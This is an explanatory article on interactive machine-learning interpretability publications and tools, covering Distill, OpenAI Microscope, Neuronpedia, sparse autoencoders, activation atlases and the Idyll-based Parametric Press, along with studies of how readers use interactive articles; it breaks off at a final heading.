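# Interactive research articles and linked visualisation tools in machine-learning interpretability

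## What an interactive interpretability article shows and what it links to

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network, the kind of program behind image classifiers and chatbots. Researchers publish much of this work as interactive web articles, whose figures respond when the reader hovers, clicks or changes a setting. Many of these articles also link to a tool, a separate website with further evidence. Distill, the journal of interactive machine-learning articles, published some of the best-known examples, and several of them relied on OpenAI Microscope, a site with a public page for every neuron in a handful of image models.

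Interactive articles suit interpretability research partly because a claim often concerns one component among thousands or millions. Neuronpedia, an open-source site for exploring the insides of AI models, covers 8.6 million neurons in ten models, according to its *Introduction*. An author can show the evidence for three or four of them in the text and has to send the reader elsewhere for the rest.

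### Neurons, layers and activations

A neural network passes numbers through successive layers of neurons. Each neuron turns the numbers from the previous layer into one new number, its activation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studies InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Each neuron in InceptionV1 takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations and then applies ReLU, which keeps a positive result and replaces a negative one with zero.

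Suppose a neuron has three inputs, from neurons that respond to wheels, car windows and fur, with weights of 0.6, 0.9 and −0.8. (These numbers are invented. Real neurons have many more inputs and usually add a constant, the bias.) On a photograph of a car, the inputs are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. The weighted sum is 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.7, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the activation is 1.7. On a photograph of a dog, the inputs are 0, 0.2 and 3.0. The sum is −2.22, which ReLU changes to 0. A researcher who tried many photographs might call this neuron a car detector. Training set the weights, but the name is the researcher's hypothesis about what makes the activation high.

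An image network applies the same neuron at every position in the picture, so the neuron's full output is a grid of numbers, which researchers call a channel. They often use "neuron", "unit" and "channel" loosely for the same thing. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its neurons has one activation per token.

### Two kinds of evidence

Feature visualisation produces an artificial image that makes a chosen neuron respond strongly. It amounts to a search for the image

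$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\,\big[\,a(x) - \lambda R(x)\,\big]$$

where $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation on image $x$, $R(x)$ measures how unnatural the image is, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that counts. *Feature Visualization* (2017), the Distill article that worked through the method in detail, begins from random noise. A program runs the noise through the network and computes the derivative of the activation with respect to the pixels, which indicates whether a slightly brighter or darker pixel would raise the activation. It changes all the pixels a little in the helpful direction, runs the new image through the network, and repeats.

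Without the penalty, the search ends in high-frequency noise that excites the neuron but looks like no photograph. Researchers have several remedies, and each has drawbacks. They can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, which is the most literal version of $R(x)$, but this also discourages genuine edges. They can shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small changes build up. Or they can train a separate model of natural images and search only among the pictures it can generate. This gives the most photorealistic results, but makes it hard to tell which parts come from the neuron and which from the image model. A feature visualisation therefore reflects the choice of penalty as well as the neuron.

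Dataset examples are simpler. A program runs a large collection of real images or texts through the network, records the neuron's activation on each, and keeps those with the highest activations. It can also keep examples with weaker activations, which may look quite different from the top ones.

Optimised images and dataset examples support different conclusions. Olah and colleagues argue that an optimised image establishes a causal link, since everything in it is there because it raised the activation. Dataset examples test what the neuron responds to in practice, and can reveal a second kind of input that the optimised image missed. Unit 143 in InceptionV1's layer mixed4a shows why both are useful. The first optimised image in *Feature Visualization* had eyes and downward curves, which suggested the tops of dogs' heads. Some images in a further set, optimised to differ from one another,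 had no eyes, so fur seemed more likely. The dataset examples broadly confirmed this, and included a photograph of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn that top dataset examples tend to suggest a plausible explanation even for an arbitrarily chosen mixture of neurons. They treat any description based on such examples as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

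### Polysemantic neurons and sparse autoencoders

Some neurons resist a single description. For unit 55 in layer mixed4e, the optimised images in *Feature Visualization* showed cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues returned to this neuron in 2020 and described it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. (The two descriptions do not quite match, but the layer and number do, so a reader can be sure that both concern the same neuron.)

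Polysemantic neurons make it hard to follow a computation from layer to layer. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them in effect covers 25 connections. The likely cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by spreading each property over several of them. Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector in layer mixed4c of InceptionV1. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly respond to dogs, which does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

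A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo this mixing. It is a small second network, which researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the decomposition (with slightly different letters) as

$$\mathbf{a} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{a})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

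where $\mathbf{a}$ is the list of the layer's activations on one token, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ (a fixed pattern across the neurons), $f_i(\mathbf{a})$ is the strength of that feature on this token, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. The autoencoder computes each $f_i$ much as a neuron would, with a weighted sum and a ReLU. Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides plus a penalty on the sum of the $f_i$, and the penalty pushes most of them to zero. From a layer of 512 neurons, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, Bricken and colleagues obtained 4,096 features, most of them much easier to describe.

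Different dictionaries give different features for the same network, though. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on the same layer, and Sharkey and colleagues point out that the features also depend on the text used for training. A label such as "feature 2357" therefore identifies a feature only if the dictionary is also named. Rewriting activations as features also loses information. When researchers replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with the output of a dictionary of 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

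### Victor's explorable explanations

The idea that readers should be able to check an argument while reading it predates these articles. In *Explorable Explanations*, the designer Bret Victor (2011) described an active reader as someone who asks questions, considers alternatives and doubts the author. He complained that books and websites give such a reader no tools for doing so, and offered three prototypes.

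The first was a "reactive document" about a Californian proposal to charge car owners $18 a year for state parks. The reader can drag the $18 up or down, and the predicted budget and visitor numbers change in the next paragraph. His explorable example took a textbook description of an audio filter and let the reader vary its two settings, which reveals that the textbook's formula for one of them is only an approximation. His example of the third, contextual information, was a passage that ranked California first among American states in wind power. A search opened beside the text showed Texas and Iowa ahead.

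Victor thought the author has to guide readers rather than leave them alone with a widget, and that the text has to make sense to someone who touches nothing. He disliked how the term was later used, writing in a 2024 postscript that it had come to mean "any article with interactive pictures". He recommended Distill, but observed that almost all such articles teach, whereas he had wanted authors to argue, using models that a sceptic could open and modify.

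Most interpretability articles come closest to Victor's third prototype. Readers can seldom change the network, but they can look up evidence that the author did not select. There is little evidence on whether interactivity itself helps readers understand or believe an explanation. *Why Change My Design* (Lo, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compared an explorable explanation of misleading charts with four other methods, such as text and annotation, in two online experiments of 125 people each. Participants became better at spotting bad charts, but there was no significant difference between the methods. Each experiment had only about 25 people per method, so only a large difference was likely to be detected.

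### From a claim to the stored examples

When OpenAI introduced Microscope, it illustrated the site's purpose with a claim one researcher might make to another: neuron 4c:447 of InceptionV1 is a car detector, built from a wheel detector (4b:373) and a window detector (4b:237). A figure beside this claim might show the three neurons and the weights between them. Each identifier gives a layer and a number, and links to a feature page, a web page with its own address that gathers the evidence about one neuron or feature. A reader who doubts the claim can use the optimised image and stored dataset examples there to judge whether 4b:373 responds to wheels.

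Everything hangs on the identifier, and projects differ in how much they put into it.

| Identifier | Network | Layer or dictionary | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4c:447 | InceptionV1, which the text has to name separately | Layer mixed4c | Neuron 447 |
| A/1/2357 | "A", one of two small language models that Bricken and colleagues trained | Dictionary from training run 1 | Feature 2357 |
| gpt2-small@0-res-jb:14057 | GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model | Dictionary 0-res-jb | Feature 14057 |

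The last form is the most explicit. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, the same three parts make up the page's address, and a small change to the address returns the data in a machine-readable format.

On Neuronpedia, for example, the page for feature 8337 in layer 23 of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, has a short label at the top, "elements and attributes related to web development and embedded scripts", which another language model wrote. Below it are the tokens that the feature makes more likely to come next, led by "embed", "embedded" and "embedding", and the share of tokens on which the feature is active, 0.54 per cent. The page also lists a dictionary of 16,384 features and a collection of 36,864 text excerpts of 128 tokens each, about 4.7 million tokens. A reader can question the label from this page, because the favoured tokens also include "integration", a word hardly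 confined to web development.

Each step of the chain can fail differently. A server has to respond at the address. When Lo and colleagues tried to revisit 1,143 web pages and posts about misleading charts in January 2023, they could retrieve only 992, a loss of 13 per cent. The pages and posts came mostly from blogs and social media, so the figure is only a rough guide to research sites.

A viewer's usefulness depends on which data it stores. OpenAI also built a viewer for the features of its own sparse autoencoders, and the software developer Simon Willison pointed out a notice on it that the examples came from The Pile, a public text collection, instead of OpenAI's internal training data. Someone using that viewer can see how a feature behaves on The Pile but has to assume that it behaves similarly on other data.

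The identifier must also refer to an exact version of the model, because neuron 447 in a separately trained copy is a different neuron. OpenAI joked about having to ask which of the five versions of InceptionV1 a colleague meant. A page for the wrong version would load with no sign of the mistake.

Finally, the reader's browser has to run the code that draws the figure, and sometimes the network itself. In *GAN Lab*, an interactive tool for learning about generative adversarial networks (pairs of networks in which one fakes data and the other tries to spot the fakes), the whole model trains inside the browser. Kahng, Thorat and colleagues (2018) chose this because even a few simultaneous users can overload a powerful server. It was possible because their networks are tiny and their data are points on a plane. A language model with billions of parameters is much harder to run this way. Neuronpedia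 lets readers type in their own text and see how strongly a feature activates. *Announcing Neuronpedia* justifies this test by noting that the examples that activate a feature most can mislead. The site runs the models for its visitors, so they need no special hardware, but they can't run the test if the service stops.

### Figures built in, embedded or linked

An article can include or link to figures and tools in three ways. It can have a figure built in, so that the figure's code and data load with the text. It can embed a figure from another site in an iframe, which displays one web page inside another. Or it can have an ordinary link in the text.

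*Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) combines built-in figures with an embedded tool. The figures explain a sparse autoencoder step by step, then map 16,384 features of a Gemma model, each with a label that appears when the reader hovers over it. The article ends with an embedded Neuronpedia demonstration in which the reader can strengthen a feature and see how the model's answers change. If Neuronpedia went offline, readers would lose this demonstration but could still use the built-in figures.

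According to Neuronpedia's *Embed Features (iframe)*, an author can embed any feature by adding a short setting to the address of its page, and on the discussion site LessWrong the author only has to paste the address. Other settings hide the label or the plots, or fill in a text for the reader to test. A frame narrower than 640 pixels lists five favoured tokens instead of ten. The same feature can therefore look different in two articles. The embedded display can also change after publication, because visitors to Neuronpedia can add explanations and vote on them, whereas a figure built into the article changes only when its author edits it.

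A plain link takes the most effort to use, because the reader has to leave the argument, make sense of an unfamiliar page and find the way back. Victor thought that readers constantly weigh curiosity against laziness, and that small savings of effort decide whether they check anything. But when a link breaks, the reader loses less than when a frame breaks, if the sentence gives the identifier. A determined reader who has the model, the layer and the number can load the same network, run a dataset through it and sort the examples again.

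## Distill, the journal of interactive machine-learning articles

Distill was an online journal for machine-learning articles, many of them with interactive figures. It published its first pieces in 2016, launched formally on 20 March 2017, and stopped taking submissions in July 2021. Shan Carter and Chris Olah of Google Brain, then Google's AI research group, were the founding editors. OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research, a research group attached to the start-up investor Y Combinator, supported the launch.

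Three announcements went out that day, each with a title beginning *Distill*. Carter and Olah (2017), writing for Google, complained that machine learning had plenty of journals and conferences but none devoted to interactive explanations, so people who made such explanations got little academic credit. They promised a journal, prizes and software tools. Nielsen (2017), a steering committee member writing for Y Combinator, wanted readers to become "users" who could change a model inside an article, try out a hypothesis and immediately see the result. Brockman and Karpathy (2017) announced for OpenAI that Andrej Karpathy would sit on the steering committee and Greg Brockman would help fund a prize for clear explanations, open to work published anywhere.

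### Turning a web page into a citable article

Researchers who made something that didn't fit in a PDF often also wrote a conventional paper about it so that there was something to cite. Distill's *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, the journal's home page, calls these "proxy papers" and objects to the duplicated effort. Distill instead gave the web article itself the usual features of a publication. The journal had an ISSN, the serial number that libraries use, and its articles appeared in Google Scholar. Each article had a DOI, a permanent identifier that keeps working if the article's address changes, provided the publisher updates the record. Authors had to release their work under a Creative Commons licence that lets others reuse it with credit.

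Peer review took place on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss problems with it. According to Distill's instructions, an author put the article's source in a GitHub repository and emailed the editors. An editor spent one to four weeks judging whether the article suited the journal. Outside reviewers then posted their comments as GitHub issues, normally over one to three months. On publication, Distill made the repository public, including the reviews, and moved it to the journal's GitHub account. Readers could then raise further issues, and if an author ignored a serious one, Distill could display it in the article's margin.

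Distill's template formatted citations and footnotes automatically. According to Distill's guide for authors, an article could be a single HTML file with one extra line that loaded a script. The author marked each citation with a short tag and a key. The script replaced the tag with a number, showed the full reference when the reader hovered over it, and added the reference to a bibliography at the end. Footnotes worked similarly. Distill saved the finished layout into the page when it published the article.

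Authors had to design their own figures, because the template did not generate them. The guide recommended programming moving or clickable diagrams with D3, a general-purpose JavaScript library. Distill warned prospective authors that an outstanding article often took more than 100 hours to write and illustrate.

### Figures tied to neurons

*Feature Visualization*, one of the journal's interpretability articles, connects its pictures to specific neurons by giving layer and unit numbers in the captions. Many figures put the optimised images next to dataset examples. An appendix shows every channel in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), so a reader who suspects that the authors picked the tidiest neurons for the figures can look at the others. In the caption to a figure of random neuron mixtures, the authors state that they hand-picked mixtures that were easy to interpret. According to Google's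 post about the article, readers can also add pairs of neurons together and use sliders to try out the optimisation techniques.

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) examine how InceptionV1 processes a photograph of a Labrador. Each position in the image produces a long list of activations. They replace each neuron's number with its optimised image and sort the images by activation strength, calling the result a semantic dictionary. The reader sees pictures suggesting a floppy ear, a dog's snout or fur instead of channel numbers. Hovering over a picture shows a heatmap of where in the photograph that channel was active and the categories it supported. Clicking it leads to the channels in earlier layers that contributed most to it and those in later layers that it supported most.

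This makes a layer much easier to browse, but every figure now depends on the optimised images being accurate. If a neuron responds to cats and cars but its picture shows only a cat, readers will misread the neuron wherever it appears. The article's section on this risk mentions such neurons and suggests showing several varied images for each. The figures also come with notebooks, which mix text with runnable code and run on Google's servers at the click of a button. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) released the notebooks in a Google post with the same title as the article, together with Lucid, the software library that produced the images.

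### How an activation atlas is made

A semantic dictionary covers one photograph at a time. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) wanted an overview of everything a layer responds to. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* opens with a large map of hundreds of small, dreamlike pictures, with plants in one region and buildings in another. The reader can zoom in, switch to another layer of InceptionV1, or highlight the parts of the map that matter for a chosen category.

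To make a map, the researchers took a million random photographs from ImageNet, on which the network was trained, and ran them through it. The neurons respond at hundreds of positions in each photograph, but the researchers kept the activations from only one, chosen at random away from the edges. Each photograph contributed one list of perhaps 512 numbers, recording how the layer responded to one patch of the image.

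UMAP, a method for flattening data with many dimensions, then gave each list a position on a two-dimensional map. It is designed to put similar lists near each other, though it can't preserve all the relationships between them. The authors laid a grid over the map and averaged the lists in each cell.

The final step turns each average back into a picture. This is feature visualisation again, except that the target is a pattern across all the neurons. Call the average $v$ and the activations produced by a candidate image $h$. The simplest measure of a match is the dot product $h \cdot v$, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. But an image can get a high dot product by exciting one neuron very strongly and neglecting the rest. The authors therefore maximised

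$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert)^{n}}$$

which is the dot product multiplied by the $n$th power of the cosine similarity. The cosine similarity equals 1 when the two lists have the same proportions and is smaller when they don't. Suppose a layer has only two neurons and the average is (3, 4). (These numbers are invented.) An image with activations (10, 0) has a dot product of 30, while one that reproduces (3, 4) exactly has only 25. With $n = 1$, the scores become 18 and 25, and the faithful image wins.

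Each cell also has a label, such as "lemon" or "web site", chosen from the network's 1,000 categories. The label is the category whose score the activations in the cell's patches are estimated to raise most on average. For each patch and category, the estimate is the sum of all the activations, each multiplied by the rate at which the category's score would increase if that activation increased. This treats the rest of the network as linear, which is only an approximation for most layers. In early layers the labels are close to arbitrary, because a texture on its own is little help in choosing a category.

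The labels are easy to misread even in the middle of the network. On the map of layer mixed4c, some cells show only water but have labels such as "starfish" and "hippopotamus". The second label means that water counts as evidence for a hippopotamus, not that the cell contains a hippopotamus detector.

### The whale and the baseball

Carter and colleagues also drew maps for single categories and for pairs of categories that the network might confuse. The map for "great white shark" has the expected water and triangular fins, but also something that looks like a baseball. At that point in the network, the activations behind this picture contribute to the categories for various kinds of ball, most strongly "baseball". The researchers guessed that the network was using the same detector for the red stitching on a baseball and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

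If so, adding a baseball to a picture should make the network more likely to classify it as a shark. They pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top classification changed to "great white shark". When they enlarged the baseball, the top classification became "baseball".

One photograph could be a fluke, so they tested sets of ten patches, each set on 1,000 photographs from the original category. The sets included the baseball and patches from other comparisons, such as noodles, which were meant to make the model label a frying pan as a wok. The patches produced the predicted mistake in about two in five photographs, and in about half when they chose the best corner and size for each photograph. They also compared the patches with squares of random noise, in case a patch worked merely by covering part of the original object.

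The result is modest as an attack. Patches that a computer optimises to fool a network work far more reliably, and the test covered only one network, on photographs from its own training set. But it is a good check on the map, because a person used the map to predict a strange mistake and then observed it in a test that did not involve the map. Anyone can repeat the test with InceptionV1 and pictures of a whale and a baseball.

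### What the map depends on

An atlas can only contain patterns that occur in the sampled images. A sample of only street scenes would have produced a map with no region for whales, even though the network was the same. "Activation Atlas" reports that the people on its maps had a rather uniform skin colour, and suggests that this reflected the photographs in ImageNet. The size of the sample seems to matter less, since 100,000 images were often enough.

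The map also depends on UMAP's settings, which can change the layout considerably, and a different flattening method might give a different map. If the grid cells are too large, averaging can hide important features, and the average of two unlike patterns may not resemble any real patch. "Activation Atlas" traces smooth paths across the map, for example from water to beach to rocky cliffs, but warns that it is not known what these paths look like in the original space. Similar features also land in unrelated places on the maps for different layers, so a reader cannot follow one feature from layer to layer by its position.

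The researchers tried replacing the grid with several clustering algorithms, which would have guaranteed that each picture stood for a genuine group of activations. They kept the grid, partly because it made zooming easier and partly because the clusters' pictures looked worse and were harder to interpret. That choice is reasonable for an illustration, but it makes the clarity of the pictures weak evidence that the network's own concepts are equally clear.

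The interactive figures help with some of these problems. Carter and colleagues admit that they cherry-picked the close-ups in their comparison of fireboats and streetcars, but readers can explore other categories and layers to see whether those close-ups are typical. However, the article has no control for changing the sample of images. An atlas takes between several minutes and several hours to compute, which is too long for an interactive figure. In Google's post about the article, Carter (2019) points readers who want to make their own atlases to a set of notebooks.

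### A journal whose editors were also its authors

Olah co-wrote all three of these articles while editing the journal, and Carter co-wrote the two later ones. Distill's policy for such cases was to appoint an acting editor at arm's length from the authors. Ian Goodfellow handled the review for *Feature Visualization*, Justin Gilmer for *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, and Phillip Isola for the atlas article. Each article had three reviewers, and their reviews are public.

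Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, questioned Distill's independence in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), where he said it was tempting to dismiss it as a "corporate vanity journal". He counted ten pieces in the journal, only one of them from 2018. Of 26 authors, 21 worked at Google and 12 were editors of the journal. He must have been counting bylines, since the 12 editors were three people. Carter and Olah had called Distill an independent organisation, but Anderson could find no record of one, and Google owned the web domain. He also found no sign of the first prize, which was due at the start of 2018.

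Anderson's objections in this article are mainly about ownership, independence and output. Some accounts of Distill cite it as a complaint that the launch was overhyped, but he doesn't use that word. The charge of hype applies better to Nielsen's hopes, since readers of the atlas article can explore precomputed results but have to leave it for a notebook to do anything like the experiments he had in mind. The education writer Stephen Downes defended Distill on downes.ca, replying that people already took the journal seriously and that scholarly publishers, not Distill, needed to adapt.

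### Why the editors stopped

On 2 July 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus, which has since become indefinite. The editors were volunteers with other jobs. They had spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, improving diagrams, writing and structure. They later cut back, but every article still needed a lot of attention. Their advice often came too late to be of much use, because the author had already settled the article's basic design.

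This help was also hard to reconcile with the editors' role as judges. An editor might spend weeks encouraging an author and then have to reject the article. An editor who contributed enough to deserve co-authorship could no longer judge the article impartially, and adding an editor as an author would invite more criticism like Anderson's. The editors had already held back several of their own articles for this reason, although they thought readers would have valued them. Several volunteers burned out, and reviews became slow.

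When Distill launched, Carter and Olah hoped that a proper journal would earn interactive work academic credit, and that more people would then produce it. By 2021, the editors no longer believed this. They thought that open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and that a journal like Distill did not persuade conservative ones. They concluded that the main bottleneck was the effort each article took and the shortage of people with both scientific and design skills.

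They based this on their own experience and gave no figures. The journal's slow start is consistent with it. Distill had famous backers, a ready-made template and tens of thousands of readers per article, but Anderson counted only ten pieces by June 2018. High standards for acceptance may also have kept the number down.

### Self-publication and peer review

The editors recommended that most authors publish their articles themselves, which is fast and lets them choose any subject and format. When authors work for different organisations and don't want to publish on one another's blogs, a separate website for the article can provide neutral ground, as a journal would. The researcher David Ha and his collaborators had already published this way, using Distill's template.

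In their notice, Distill's editors also acknowledged the benefits peer review can offer. Reviewers can catch errors and save other researchers from reading weak papers. They can push rival groups to engage with each other's criticism, and give feedback to junior researchers who have nobody else to ask. The process may be fairer if authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. But the editors doubted that ordinary journals achieve these things efficiently. They argued that most papers have only a handful of readers, and that reviewers had put far more energy into Distill's public discussions of contested work than into routine reports. They preferred to concentrate review on important or controversial papers and rely on informal comments from colleagues for the rest.

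Informal comments work well for researchers at large laboratories who have knowledgeable friends nearby. A student without such contacts loses more when a journal closes, and the editors had no replacement ready, though they hoped to find better ways of helping. Readers also lose the chance to see reviewers' concerns, as they can in the public reviews of the atlas article, because comments exchanged privately before self-publication usually stay private.

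### What is left in 2025 and 2026

Distill's articles are still online, and its template remains free to use. Several publishers have adapted the template or built something similar. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, has a track for blog posts, and its 2025 instructions include a Distill-style example. Under the 2026 instructions, ICLR Blogposts' *A more open process*, authors write in Markdown, a simple text format, and have a folder for interactive figures. Data Brain Mind, another research blog, borrowed the conference's template, which it credits in *Creating a Blog Post in Markdown*. *The Distill Template* adapts the journal's design for technical blogs in general.

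Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, released a more elaborate successor. The company's *Bringing paper to life* (2025) places the project "in the direct continuity of Distill". Authors write in Markdown and don't need to know web programming for the basic layout. The software also produces a PDF automatically and lets authors give any figure its own link. Published examples include *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide to training language models, and *FineVision*, which presents a dataset for models that handle both images and text. Such templates save time on layout and citations, but someone still has to design and program good figures.

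Peer review of interactive articles has also returned. In November 2025, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) introduced Beyond PDF, a web-based submission format that allows interactive figures and videos. TMLR uses double-blind review and puts technical correctness ahead of a paper's perceived importance. Distill's reviewers also had to insist on outstanding communication, and bringing articles up to that standard was largely what wore its editors out.

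## The Parametric Press and Idyll: what readers do and how long web articles last

The Parametric Press is a digital magazine of interactive articles. Its first issue, on science and society, came out in 2019, and its second, on climate change, in 2020. Two of its three editors, Matthew Conlen and Fred Hohman, also co-wrote a survey of sixty interactive articles that Distill published in 2020. According to the Parametric Press's *About Us*, authors submitted only ideas, and the editors then helped with the writing, design and programming. Distill's editors, by contrast, often gave their advice too late. The Parametric Press's first issue had five articles and took four months.

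Publishers seldom save an archive copy of an article on publication or record in detail what readers do with it. The Parametric Press archived each of its articles this way, and Conlen and two colleagues separately kept detailed records of what readers did with three other interactive articles.

### How Idyll works

The magazine runs on Idyll, an open-source markup language for interactive articles, which Conlen created. He describes it in his doctoral thesis, *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles* (Conlen, 2021). Authors write in an extended form of Markdown and insert components such as sliders, buttons and charts, linked by shared variables. For example, an author can define a variable for the number of snacks someone eats, attach a slider to it, and write a sentence with a calorie count calculated from it. When the reader moves the slider, Idyll changes the variable and updates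 the sentence. Without Idyll, the author would have to write code to detect the slider's movement, redo the calculation and replace the text.

Idyll turns the markup into an ordinary web page before publication. When the page loads in a browser, a script connects the controls to the variables. Authors who want an unusual graphic still have to program it themselves.

The variables also make it easy to record what readers do. The variables normally describe an article's complete state, so a log of every change to them, with the scroll position and the time, captures nearly all of a reader's activity.

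### Three articles and their readers

For *Capture & Analysis of Active Reading Behaviors for Interactive Articles* (2019), Conlen, Kale and Heer added such logs to three Idyll articles and promoted them on sites such as Twitter, Reddit and Hacker News. *Beat Basics* explains two musical rhythms with wheels that play when the cursor passes over them. *The Beginner's Guide to Dimensionality Reduction* uses artworks to introduce methods for flattening data, including UMAP, the method used for the activation atlas. *How To: Tune a Guitar* lets readers pluck and tune an on-screen guitar. The paper reports more than 50,000 sessions in total, and the counts for the three articles in Conlen's thesis add up to about 72,000.

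| Article | Sessions | Median time, desktop | Median time, mobile | Desktop readers who reached the end | Desktop readers who used an interactive part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beat Basics* | 10,000 | 86 s | 20 s | 73% | 85% played a rhythm |
| *Dimensionality Reduction* | 7,055 | 116 s | 40 s | 76% | 45% opened details of an algorithm |
| *Tune a Guitar* | 55,193 | 78 s | 41 s | 45% | 23% tuned all six strings |

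The last column depends heavily on what counts as use. The rhythm wheels respond to hovering, so some of the 85 per cent counted as using them may only have moved the mouse across the page. Still, the median reader switched between the two rhythms six times, roughly as the text suggested. Readers have to click to open the details of an algorithm, and only about 15 per cent did so and then explored the resulting picture.

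Readers used an article's main figure much more than its optional extras. The median desktop reader of the guitar article plucked strings 22 times and made 42 tuning adjustments. Only 14 per cent played an example of beat frequencies, a more advanced way to tune, and 2 per cent changed its settings. The median reader of the *Beginner's Guide* never touched its slider. Readers who did mostly dragged it all the way to the other end. One of the article's authors had said beforehand that a button might have been better if people used the slider that way.

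Reaching the end of an article is weak evidence of having read it. Many people scrolled quickly to the bottom and left, which helps explain why most readers of *Beat Basics* reached the end even though the median visit lasted under a minute and a half. Others skimmed the whole page first, then returned to the top and read properly. The guitar article lost more readers before the end, probably because it was the longest and reached the most general audience. Some of its readers spent a long time tuning the guitar near the top and skimmed the rest.

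The median time mobile readers spent was between 23 and 52 per cent of the median for desktop readers. In the guitar article, 34 per cent of mobile readers tried to tune the guitar, and 6 per cent tuned all six strings. Of the mobile readers who reached the end of the *Beginner's Guide*, 38 per cent opened the details of an algorithm, compared with 59 per cent on desktop. Part of the gap exists because the articles were designed for larger screens, and many features were static or missing on phones. Mobile devices accounted for about half the sessions of the guitar article. Like Victor, Conlen concludes that the text has to make sense to someone who ignores the controls.

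The New York Times has said that only a fraction of its readers interact with its graphics, and has suggested that designers move away from interactivity. Conlen complains that many designers now treat this remark as a rule, although the newspaper has published little data to support it. His own results don't really contradict it. Many of his readers came from forums where people share interactive articles, whereas most people open a newspaper for the news. Even so, his readers ignored most optional controls. A researcher checking a claim about a neuron has a stronger reason to click than either audience.

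### Five benefits, and details on demand

In their survey, Conlen, Hohman and their co-authors credit interactive articles with five benefits. They can connect people with data, for instance by animating individual lives instead of showing an average. They can make systems playful, as when readers adjust a simulated flock of birds. They can prompt reflection by asking readers to guess the rest of a chart before revealing it. They can personalise a story, for example with climate data for the reader's home town. They can also reduce how much readers must take in at once.

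The main technique for this last purpose is details on demand, which keeps an overview visible while the reader opens more information about one part of it. For example, Wikipedia shows a preview when a reader hovers over a link. The idea goes back at least to StretchText, a 1960s proposal for text that readers could expand or contract in place.

Interpretability articles rely on this technique more than most. A diagram of three neurons can stay simple because readers can click to see the optimised images and dataset examples. A figure like the Labrador photograph in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* would be unreadable if it showed every channel's heatmap at once.

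However, many readers never open optional details. In the *Beginner's Guide*, 41 per cent of the desktop readers who reached the end had not opened the descriptions of the other algorithms, which they would have needed to use these methods competently. An article should therefore show any dataset example that casts doubt on the name its author gave a neuron, and link to the other examples.

### Do readers learn more?

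There is little good evidence that interactive articles teach better than static ones. Most of the relevant experiments test single techniques. Kim and colleagues, whose work Conlen cites, found that people remembered data better if they had first tried to predict it. Hohman called the improvement "moderate" in an interview for Storybench's *How interactive, visual storytelling helps readers better retain information*. Zhi and colleagues found that readers understood a story better as a slideshow than as a page that changed as they scrolled. These results can help an author choose between two designs, but they don't show whether a whole interactive article teaches better than a good static one.

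In many studies that favoured animation, the animated version may have contained more information than the still pictures. A fair test would give both groups the same content, which is difficult when an interactive figure is meant to show hundreds of cases.

Lo and colleagues compared an explorable explanation with other formats in their experiments on misleading charts and found no significant difference. Each experiment had about 25 people per method, which gave it an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations between two methods, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage.

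In *Crossing the Chasm*, Snyder, Stone and Heer (2026) still treat it as an open question when explorable explanations and Idyll articles help people learn. They are unlikely to be hostile to the format, since Jeffrey Heer supervised Conlen's thesis and co-wrote the study of readers.

### Matuschak's objection

Even an article that teaches well may be of little use in research. Andy Matuschak, co-author of the interactive textbook *Quantum Country*, has objected that representations made to explain things seldom help researchers discover anything. This might be because someone writing an explanation already knows the answer and can choose an example that shows it clearly, while a researcher often has messy data and doesn't know what to look for.

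The tools researchers use every day partly support his view. Data scientists explore data in computational notebooks such as Jupyter, which Conlen distinguishes from interactive articles because notebooks are built around writing code. To analyse their reader data, he and his colleagues used UMAP, which was a research method before the *Beginner's Guide* explained it. They built a new tool, Readuction, instead of reusing the guide's figures. It places similar sessions near each other on a map, so the researchers could select a group and see how long those readers had spent on each section.

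The objection is weaker when a figure can show cases that its author has not yet interpreted. The on-screen guitar can only teach people to tune a guitar, but the activation atlas can also be used for research. Carter and colleagues presented it in an explanatory article and used it to predict that adding a baseball to a picture of a whale would make the model classify it as a shark. Others can make atlases from their own images. A page of dataset examples can also help both readers who doubt a neuron's name and researchers who have yet to name it.

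### Why interactive articles break

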